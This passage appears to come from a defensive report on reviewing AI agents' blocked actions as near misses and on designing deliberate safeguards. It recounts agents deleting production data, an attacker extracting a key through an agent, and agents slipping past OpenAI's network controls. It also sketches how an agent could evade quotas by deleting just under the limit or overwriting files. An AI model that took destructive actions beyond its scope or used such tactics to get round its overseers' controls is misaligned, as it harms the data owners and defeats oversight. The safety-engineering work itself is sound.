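| 3 | Delete the payroll folder | Permission denied |
| 4 | Email the customer list to an outside address | Service unavailable |
| 5 | Delete "atlas_old" | Not found |
| 6 | Overwrite the shared price list | Timed out |
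| 7 | Delete 40,000 invoices, one at a time | Too many requests, after the first 1,000 |
| 8 | Read the agent's own team's report | Too many requests |

A request that times out may still have taken effect. In the first step, the reviewer opens the price list and finds that its contents have changed, so entry 6 is an incident and needs repair rather than a near-miss review. Entry 7 is partly an incident because 1,000 invoices are gone.

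The second step removes entries 1 and 8, because the agent was entitled to take both actions. The reviewer can't tell the agent's temporary file from the sales archive by the error alone, so they have to know who owns what.

For the third and fourth steps, the reviewer asks the owners of the files and services what happened.

| Action | Why it failed | Would it fail on a retry? | Would it fail after the upgrade? |
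|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the sales archive | A reporting program had it open (friction) | Yes, until the program closes it | No, because Linux allows the deletion |
| Delete the payroll folder | An administrator had withheld permission (safeguard) | Yes | Yes, if the administrator sets the same permission on the new server |
| Email the customer list | The mail service was overloaded (friction) | Probably not | Probably not, since the upgrade doesn't affect the mail service |
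| Delete "atlas_old" | The agent mistyped the name (agent error) | No, if the agent looks up the name | No, for the same reason |
| Delete the invoices | The server's general request limit stopped it (friction) | Yes, until the next hour | Only after 10,000 deletions |

The fifth step uses the nuclear calculation. The reporting program has the sales archive open on 19 days out of 20, so the lock's chance of failing is 1/20. If the deletion did go through, the company would restore the archive from a backup, and suppose that one restoration in ten fails. Given the attempt, the chance of losing the archive for good is

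on the old server: 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.5%

on the new server: 1 × 1/10 = 10%

The upgrade makes the same attempt 20 times as dangerous, and the log entry gave the company a chance to find this out before the move.

The customer list was the more serious near miss. If the mail service is overloaded 2% of the time, the email would get through the other 98%, and no backup can recall a list that has reached a stranger. By this calculation, "Service unavailable" marks the closest escape in the log, though it may be the least alarming error. An overload that rare gives almost no protection, so the reviewer should examine the agent's attempt rather than the mail service's capacity.

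For the invoices, the useful figure is the size of the loss. The agent stopped at the first refusal, after 1,000 deletions. On the new server, the first refusal would come after 10,000 deletions, and without any limit the agent would have deleted all 40,000 invoices.

### METR's stolen key

In March 2026, an outside attacker stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and used it for three weeks before anyone there recognised the problem. The key was a credential that gave programs access to an AI developer's public models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) separates security reports, which normally involve an attacker and a victim, from safety reports, which concern harm that an AI system does to others. The METR theft was a security incident, but the reasons nobody noticed it also apply to agent logs.

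According to METR (2026), a researcher was running agents on a rented cloud server behind a Google login. AI had written most of the software, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent to reveal the key. The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, but the developer had given METR the credits for free.

METR gives three reasons for missing it:

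1. Staff were used to heavy usage and to large numbers of odd rate-limit errors, many of them spurious.
2. The internal dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to all users.
3. Because METR wasn't paying, there was no natural ceiling on spending, and nobody could set a limit on keys of this kind.

The first two reasons concern how staff could have missed evidence of the theft. A sudden rise in rate-limit errors can reveal unusually heavy use. METR doesn't say whether the thief's requests caused such errors. If they did, many staff couldn't have seen them on the dashboard, and the rest had learned to ignore errors like these.

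The third reason is a missing form of incidental friction. Companies pay for AI models in order to use them, but the bill also gives someone in finance a reason to ask questions. The thief's usage was worth an average of about $28,600 a day over three weeks. At that rate, a prepaid balance of $50,000 would have run out on the second day. Free credits removed that protection, and METR had no reason to review a gift as a safety change.

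METR calls the event a near miss because the attacker got no sensitive information. A safeguard limited the harm, because METR restricts access to confidential models and data and this researcher had no such access.

Luck better explains a second event, in May. Attackers searching METR's public systems for weaknesses tested a service with a bug that could have let them read unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive model output that was there by mistake. No lock, limit or outage stood in their way, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. METR took the service offline during its first response to the attacks and restored it a few days later, still without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually reported it.

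METR has since worked to get rid of meaningless alerts and has added spending alerts to keys where it can. It also monitors keys for unusual use.

### Too many errors and too few totals

A real log is much longer than eight lines. In Boundary-Bench, the strictest policy blocked 5,800 actions in 2,051 trials, or about 2.8 per trial. At that rate, a company running 1,000 agent sessions a day would log about 2,800 blocked actions. Grouping repeated requests to the same destination would reduce that to about 1,250, if agents repeat requests as often as in those trials. A program could then set aside actions on files that belong to the agent's own task.

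For the rest, the reviewer can take a random sample. If 300 sampled errors include no harmful attempts, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the errors are harmful. Even then, 1,250 errors a day could include as many as 12 harmful attempts.

Automated monitoring helps, but it has gaps. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, warn that the burden of checking alerts grows as monitoring expands. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company could have an AI model read the log first, though *Replication of Agentic Security Events* acknowledges that AI agents used to study agent failures can fail in the same ways. Automatic retries also keep some failures out of the agent's log.

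Failed actions also can't show how well the environment protects the company, because that depends on the attempts that succeeded. In the invented log, six entries were out-of-scope attempts, and two of them had at least partly taken effect. That suggests a yield of 2/6, or 33%. Suppose the reviewer now checks the agent's successful commands too, and finds two more out-of-scope actions among the week's 4,000 steps. The estimates become

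attempt rate: 8 / 4,000 = 0.002

yield: 4 / 8 = 50%

With only eight attempts, the true yield could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. A company would need months of such records to tell whether an upgrade had raised the yield, and by then it would have completed the upgrade.

The totals also depend on what counts as one attempt. If the mail library tried three times to send the customer list, the server recorded three refusals but the agent's log recorded one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, counts a campaign as a single record, however many parts it has, so its percentages are shares of records, not of people or systems affected. A reviewer can count retries separately or together, as long as they choose one rule before counting and keep to it.

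### What would have happened without the lock?

The estimate of harm is based on events that didn't happen. Without the lock, the agent might have deleted the sales archive, but it might also have paused to check the contents, or someone might have stopped it.

A company can test this by rerunning the session on a copy of the server, from the step before the deletion, with the archive closed. ROGUE-AI uses a similar method, changing one element of a session at a time and judging the result by what happened to the environment rather than by the agent's account. One rerun proves little because models don't behave identically each time. If the agent deletes the archive in 14 of 20 reruns, the reviewer can multiply the earlier 10% by 0.7 to estimate a 7% chance of permanent loss on the new server.

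A failed rerun doesn't prove that the danger was imaginary. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* could not reproduce the reported behaviour in 12 replications, mostly because the original reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step. Few of the reports named the model involved, so the researchers also had to use current models instead of the originals. A company that reviews its own agent has an advantage over outside researchers if it has kept the model's version, the instructions, the conversation and the tool output.

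A harder problem is that friction may have prompted the harmful action that it then blocked. In the invented log, the agent may have turned to the sales archive only because a lock had stopped it from deleting its own temporary file in entry 1, which the reviewer discarded as harmless. Rerunning the session from the step before entry 2 would not reveal this, because the agent would already have met the first lock. The reviewer has to rerun the task from the beginning with all the locks removed.

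### What Bouke would have developers record

A near-miss review is only as good as the records behind it. Bouke's audit, which found that only 23 of 102 evaluations separated blocked attempts from successful ones, ends with a proposed standard. Under this standard, an incident report would give:

1. whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits
2. whether it had a way to stop or ask for help, and whether it tried to use it
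3. what let the action through, such as open internet access, an exposed credential, excessive permissions or a practice target that matched a real system
4. how many agents took part and how they shared information
5. when the event happened, when someone detected it and when the developer disclosed it

For evaluations, Bouke asks researchers to log the environment's response to every out-of-scope attempt and to count attempts separately from effects. Researchers would also state what counts as one attempt, how many the agent was allowed, and whether it knew the limit. A run that ended because the agent stopped safely would no longer count as the same kind of failure as one that used up its budget. The full version is a table with one row per attempt. Each row records any attempt to stop, whether the harness honoured it, and where to find the raw log.

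These fields would supply the missing totals, but they would reveal little incidental friction, because the third item on the incident list describes openings, not obstacles. A row could record that deleting the sales archive had no effect and never mention the reporting program. To find hidden protections, a report would also need fields for what stopped each blocked attempt and whether anyone maintains that obstacle to stop such attempts.

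### What stopped 1,213 AI incidents

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examined what stopped AI systems that were causing harm. Perez took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified each case, and Perez resolved their disagreements using rules set beforehand. Perez excluded cases in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

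| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The categories include only deliberate interventions and "no stop", so the lack of a row for locked files or overloaded servers doesn't show that they never stop harm. An attempt blocked by a locked file would also be unlikely to reach the database. Perez notes that people are less likely to report a stop that quietly prevented the harm.

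The figures also provide little evidence about software agents. Only 120 of the incidents involved systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision, and many of those were vehicles and robots. Something stopped 32% of these systems, compared with 18% of non-agents, but Perez considers the classification by autonomy one of the least reliable. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of cases. Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, and five needed correcting.

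The study does show how reviewers can ask about causes consistently. A review of near misses would need to add incidental friction, agent error and luck as possible answers.

### Whether reporting rules cover blocked attempts

Most official definitions leave out the deletion that a lock prevented. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main ones.

| Rule or document | What it covers | A deletion blocked by a lock |
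|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of an AI incident | Events that lead to harm | Not covered |
| OECD definition of an AI hazard | Events that could plausibly lead to an incident | Covered, if the harm would have been serious enough to count |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to property | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident at frontier developers | Not covered, except perhaps as part of deception that raises catastrophic risk |

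The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a category for near misses, but its definitions don't require anyone to report them. Ezell and colleagues point out that investigators could analyse the causes of hazards in the same way as the causes of incidents.

Article 73 does impose a duty to report serious incidents, with deadlines from two to 15 days depending on the harm. Sidhu and colleagues read the definition of a serious incident as based mainly on harm that has happened, so that it omits near misses.

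SB 53 comes closer to covering near misses. Three of its four incident categories require harm, and for stolen model weights or loss of control, that harm must be death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category doesn't require harm, so a blocked attempt could qualify. It excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and it doesn't cover mistakes that involve no deception, such as an agent taking a sales archive for rubbish. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

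The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has gone further, though its advice is not binding. According to Bouke, the panel's brief on AI agents treats the attack on Hugging Face as an early warning and calls for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. Reporting systems in both fields collect near misses, so a system closely modeled on them would also cover blocked attempts.

Other bodies already treat near misses as worth reporting. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of governance arrangements, checks whether reporting rules explicitly cover near misses. But Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for tracking them in AI.

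*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a definition of "incident" that doesn't depend on harm. Developers would make a series of claims about why their system is safe enough, and any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident. If a developer had claimed that its agent doesn't try to delete other people's data, a blocked deletion would count, whatever blocked it. The paper notes that this would give developers an incentive to make as few claims as possible.

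A wider duty to report would make confidentiality more important. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. Near misses are even more sensitive because the weakness may remain. If a company announces that only a reporting program protects its sales archive, it tells attackers when to try. METR had already changed its security when it published its account in late August, about five months after the theft. In aviation, reports go to a trusted body that keeps the source confidential, but the details of an AI developer's system might identify the developer even without a name.

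A company that reviews only its own logs doesn't have to publish anything. But the logs may contain customers' names, private emails and passwords, so the company still has to decide who can read the logs and how long to keep them.

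## Turning a hidden protection into a deliberate safeguard

A company that has reviewed its agent's failed actions knows which obstacles have been protecting it. It can replace each one with a control designed for the purpose, keep it and make someone responsible for it, or let it disappear.

### Replace it, keep it or let it go

The company needs more protection when the harm would be severe or hard to reverse. The obstacle is a good way to provide that protection if repeated attempts don't get past it and it blocks little legitimate work. The table applies these criteria to invented cases, most of them from the old file server's log.

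| What stopped the agent | Harm it prevented | Does it hold on a retry? | Cost to legitimate work | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program had the sales archive open | Serious, and sometimes permanent | Until the program closes it | Staff can't move the file | Replace with a permission |
| A general request limit interrupted the deletion of invoices | Serious, but usually reversible | Until the next hour | Backups keep hitting the limit | Replace with a quota on deletions |
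| A $500 daily spending cap stopped an agent that kept renting servers | Moderate, but the money is gone | Until midnight | Low | Keep, with an owner and a test |
| An overloaded mail service rejected the customer list | Severe and irreversible | No | High | Let the overload go, but control outgoing mail |
| A lock protected a spare copy of a public document | Trivial | Until the lock clears | Low | Let it go |

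An obstacle that prevents harm has to be actively maintained. For example, the owner of a spending cap writes down which harm it prevents and approves any change to it. Once a month, a script sets the cap on a test account to $5, spends that much and checks that the provider refuses the next request.

A company can reasonably give up an obstacle when the harm it prevents is small or something else already prevents that harm. For example, if a permission also protects a folder, the company doesn't need the open file to protect it. It should record that the permission is now the only protection, because somebody may later want to change the permission too.

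Restricting the agent's permissions is often the easiest replacement for incidental friction. If the agent never needs to delete other teams' files, its account shouldn't be able to. But this doesn't help when the agent is allowed to delete files and picks the wrong ones.

### Delayed deletion at Railway

Delayed deletion deals with that problem by keeping the data for a set time after the command. Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database that an agent deleted, already delayed deletions that customers ordered through its website. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes what happens when someone deletes a volume, or virtual disk:

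1. The server checks that the user has access. For a destructive change, the user must be an administrator and pass a second login check if they have set one up.
2. It marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours.
3. It emails the administrators.
4. It waits until somebody cancels or the time runs out.
5. If somebody cancels, it removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise it erases the data.

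In the published code, the server still deletes the volume immediately if a request doesn't ask for a delay, or doesn't identify the user or the change it belongs to. A safer design would wait when information is missing, just as Claude Code blocks an action when its server-side check returns no verdict.

The agent at PocketOS used Railway's API, which had no delay on deletions. After the incident, Railway added the same 48-hour wait to the API, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026). The agent's command had also made the customer's backups appear to be gone, so Railway now delays deleting backups too.

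Railway hadn't yet fixed the problem of the token's broad access. It already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, and a token limited to the staging environment should have made the deletion fail. But the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious, and the easiest token to create had access to the whole account. Railway said it would revisit that process.

Abdelwahab writes that the same problem can't happen again, but the delay covers Railway's own delete commands, not commands run inside a customer's database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post on Railway's forum, a customer asks for help after deleting a group of tables from a live database. The answer was that this case lacked the safeguards of the PocketOS case and that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

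A delay gives people more time to react, but they still have to notice the deletion. With a longer delay, the developer who lost 48,218 files could have had 48 hours, rather than 103 seconds, to stop the script. But if an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours end on Sunday evening, perhaps before anyone has read the email. A company that closes at weekends therefore needs a longer delay.

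The delay also uses storage. A company that deletes 50 gigabytes a day and keeps the deleted data for two more days needs room for an extra 100 gigabytes. The delay could mislead an agent whose task is to free up space. The agent might delete 50 gigabytes, see that the disk is as full as before, and look for something else to delete. The server should therefore report how much space will become free and when.

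### Quotas on destructive actions

A general request limit counts searches and backups as well as deletions, so its owner has good reasons to raise it. A quota on destructive actions leaves the other requests alone. It should count what a command destroys, not the number of commands, because a single command erased the whole PocketOS database. Such a quota could work as follows:

1. Before it runs a delete command, the server calculates how many files and gigabytes the command would remove.
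2. It adds these to everything that the company's agents have removed in the past 24 hours.
3. If the total is within the quota, the server runs the command.
4. If not, the server holds the whole command and asks a named person to approve it.

Suppose the company's agents normally delete up to 200 files a day, and the company sets the quota at 500. An agent that tried to delete 40,000 invoices one at a time would remove at most 500. If it tried to delete them all in one command, the server would hold the command and no invoices would be lost. If the company also used delayed deletion, it could recover even the 500 deleted one at a time.

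The agents need to share one quota. If the company runs 50 agents and lets each delete 500 files a day, together they can delete 25,000 a day.

### A pause before an irreversible change

A sent email can't be recalled during a recovery period, so the pause has to come before the action. Railway's website uses a similar method, called staged changes, for servers and databases. The user prepares a set of changes, sees exactly what they would alter, and can discard any of them. The changes take effect only when the user gives a final command.

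A mail server could hold each message an agent sends and show a person the recipients and attachments. It could then send the message after ten minutes unless someone objects, or wait until someone approves. A ten-minute delay may be enough for a routine meeting invitation. A customer list going to an outside address should require approval, because with only a delay, the list would go out if nobody checked the message in time.

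Approval works only if people read what they approve, and most testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts approved a dangerous command. Companies should therefore reserve these prompts for the few actions whose effects are both severe and irreversible.

### Systems made slower on purpose

Designers already slow some systems down deliberately. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) describes systems that seem inefficient at their basic technical task but use that inefficiency to serve a value such as fairness or trust. The stock exchange IEX sends all trading messages through 38 miles of coiled cable. The 350-microsecond delay is meant to reduce the advantage of very fast traders.

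The iPhone's passcode lock adds a growing delay instead. In the version Ohm and Frankle describe, the first four wrong guesses cause no delay. The fifth brings a wait of one minute, the sixth five minutes, the seventh and eighth 15 minutes each, and the ninth an hour. An owner who mistypes twice doesn't have to wait, while someone who guesses wrongly nine times waits 96 minutes in all. A company could treat deletions similarly, with a short recovery period for the first few files each day, a longer one for the next few hundred, and required approval for anything beyond that.

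Such a scheme uses quantity to tell ordinary use from suspicious use. Ohm and Frankle acknowledge that it will make mistakes in both directions, because some owners mistype seven times and some thieves guess correctly on the fifth try. An agent may delete many files in a legitimate clean-up or do disastrous damage by deleting one, so the company also has to consider what the files are worth.

Every message has to pass through IEX's cable, so the exchange doesn't need to check whether a trader has waited. Railway's original delay, by contrast, covered deletions made through the website but not those made through the API. A delay on deletions therefore belongs in the server code that does the deleting, so that it applies however the request arrives.

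Ohm and Frankle also build on Surden's account of practical barriers to spying that disappear as technology improves. They suggest that regulators could replace a lost barrier with a delay of about the same strength. A company that buys a faster disk could likewise add a waiting period before deletions, which would protect files better than the old disk did. Even on a slow disk, a deletion starts removing files in the first second, whereas a waiting period protects all of them until it ends. It also doesn't slow down people who are only reading files.

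### How bcrypt keeps pace with faster computers

Password storage shows what happens when a protection depends on slow hardware. The Unix operating system stored each password as a hash, the output of a calculation that is hard to reverse. Someone who had the hash could still guess a password, run the same calculation on it and check whether the results matched. In 1977 a computer could run the calculation, called crypt, about 3.6 times a second (Provos and Mazieres 1999, *Hardware Improvements*). Unix's designers considered this slow enough to let every user read the file of hashes.

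By 1999 a fast workstation could make more than 200,000 password guesses a second, and some systems still left the password file readable. Crypt still did the same calculation, but faster computers had removed the protection it provided.

Provos and Mazières (1999), in *A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme*, proposed a replacement called bcrypt, with a cost that administrators can adjust. If the cost setting is c, then

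number of repetitions of the slow step = 2ᶜ

Raising c by one roughly doubles the time for each guess and each legitimate login, so the limit is how long users are willing to wait. Provos and Mazières argue that if users will accept a one-second delay, the calculation should take close to a second but no longer.

*Bcrypt at 25* (Provos, 2023) reports that, with bcrypt's cost parameter set to 5, attackers could make 62.5 guesses a second in 1999 and 184,000 in 2022. These speeds come from different machines and software, so the comparison is rough. Raising the parameter from 5 to 17 would multiply the work per guess by 2¹², or 4,096, and cut the 2022 speed to about 45 guesses a second. Crypt has no such setting, and guesses against it rose from 214,000 to 6.3 billion a second over the same period.

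Somebody still has to raise the setting, and many companies didn't adopt bcrypt at all. In 2012, 13 years after bcrypt was published, attackers stole about 117 million password hashes from LinkedIn, which had used a much faster calculation to produce them. Provos attributes such failures mainly to people, costs and incentives, since good technical solutions already existed.

Some controls on agents, such as a two-day recovery period or a quota of 500 files, don't need this adjustment because they stay the same on any hardware. But a limit on computing time allows more actions as computers get faster, so its owner has to lower it regularly to keep the same protection.

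### A review before the change, and a test without the friction

Before approving a change to a system that agents can use, a reviewer can ask which harmful actions now fail only because of the thing being improved. For the move to the Linux file server, the answers might look like this:

| What becomes easier | Harmful action that could now succeed | What to do before the move |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting open files | Deleting the sales archive | Take away the agent's permission |
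| Deleting large folders quickly | Deleting the wrong project before anyone notices | Add a recovery period |
| Sending 10,000 requests an hour | Deleting thousands of invoices overnight | Add a quota on deletions |

The same question applies when the company changes the agent's model or gives it a new credential. Reviewers will miss some of the answers, but a test that removes the friction can find more of them:

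1. Copy the server, replace private data with invented data, and check that nothing in the copy leads back to the original.
2. Give the agent credentials that work only on the copy.
3. Close the open files, raise the request limits and speed up the disk.
4. Using the agent's account, have a script attempt each harmful action directly.
5. Run the agent on its usual tasks from the beginning, many times, and record both its attempts and their effects.

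The script tests what the environment allows without waiting for the agent to make a mistake. If the agent's account can delete the sales archive in the copy, one successful attempt shows it. The agent runs are slower, but they also show whether removing an obstacle changes what the agent attempts. Making one change at a time takes even longer but shows which obstacle mattered.

The first step deserves particular care, since the 48,218 files were lost through links in a copy that was meant to be safe.

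Passing this test once doesn't show that the server will still be safe next month. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI concluded that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." An invariant is a property that should always hold, such as "this agent can't delete another team's files". OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from a change to a system that seems irrelevant to security. It recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break these invariants.

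A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a barrier will hold. On July 6, after OpenAI rebuilt its package server, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server returned errors. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet through it, so a test that stopped after three attempts would have wrongly passed the server.

OpenAI is adding automated programs that regularly check whether its controls work. It was still developing much of this testing when it published its report, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. A smaller company could start with a nightly script that uses the agent's account to try to delete a decoy folder. If the folder disappears, the script alerts the owner of the permission.

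### Slower work, disabled controls and predictable limits

People switch off controls that slow down their work, as the Codex user who lost 240 gigabytes did with the sandbox. A company can make this less likely by choosing controls that rarely make people wait. Delayed deletion is better than approval in this respect, because it lets users keep working and mainly requires extra storage, while approval stops the work until somebody answers.

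A control also needs a legitimate override for emergencies. If somebody puts a file of passwords in a public folder, the company can't wait two days to remove it. Letting a second administrator end the delay early would handle such cases without giving the agent the same power.

A predictable limit is also easier to get around. An agent that knows about a quota of 500 files could delete 499 every day. It could also replace a file's contents with blank text, which destroys the data without a delete command. Ohm and Frankle note that people with opposing goals look for loopholes in deliberate delays, so designers have to anticipate those loopholes. The recovery period should cover overwritten files, and the agent's account shouldn't be able to shorten that period, raise the quota or empty the store of deleted files.

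Even then, an agent may find a flaw that nobody anticipated. OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that getting past one isn't enough. This strengthens the case for keeping some old obstacles alongside their replacements, if they add little burden and someone is responsible for them.

Predictability matters less when the agent is simply mistaken. An agent that thinks the sales archive is rubbish isn't trying to stay below a quota, and a two-day delay protects the archive even if the agent knows about it. The LEANGUARD study suggested that telling the agent about a limit can also help.

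### A working way to stop

Any obstacle a company adds will sometimes block legitimate work, and an agent that can't finish its task may try something more dangerous. Abdelwahab observes that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. ImpossibleBench suggested that giving agents a working way to call for a human can help, at least with some models.

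A refusal should therefore include the agent's options for what to do next. An agent that receives only "Error 429" has to guess. A better message would be "Daily deletion quota reached. Nothing was deleted. Retrying won't help. Ask the storage team for approval or end the task."

An agent's way of asking for help must not depend on whatever is blocked. If requests for help count towards the same quota as other requests, an agent that has used up its quota can't ask for help. The same problem arises if the agent can reach the storage team only through an overloaded mail server.

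Someone also has to answer, and if nobody does within a set time, the harness should save the agent's work and end the run so that the agent doesn't keep looking for another route all night. OpenAI is working on a similar system that would end its own tests if on-call staff don't respond to an alert within a short period.

The company can use the same isolated copy of the server to test what the agent does when it is blocked. It sets the deletion quota to zero, asks the agent to free 50 gigabytes, and sees whether the agent asks for help or starts searching for another account's credentials. It should then repeat the test with nobody available to answer.
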